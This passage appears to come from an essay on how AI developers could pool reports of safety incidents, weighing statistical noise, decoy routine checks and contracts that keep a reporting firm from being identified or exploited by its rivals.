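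Statisticians sometimes add random noise to a total so that nobody can tell whether it includes a particular report. At a common setting, the noise typically changes the total by one or two. That makes no practical difference to a count of 3,000 unstable approaches, but it makes a count of three AI incidents almost useless.

The steward would do better to send all six developers, including the one that reported the incident, the same instruction to check for a fault. If it also sent routine checks that no incident had prompted, recipients could not tell which checks came from a competitor's failure. Engineers would waste some time on the routine checks, and might start to ignore the instructions if too many checks found no fault.

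A developer that reports a serious incident should probably assume that the others will work out who sent the report, so the pool would have to protect the sender by restricting what recipients may do with the information. Nuclear operators already manage without anonymity, but AI developers compete much more directly, so they would need a contract that let the sender sue a rival for using a safety report to win customers.
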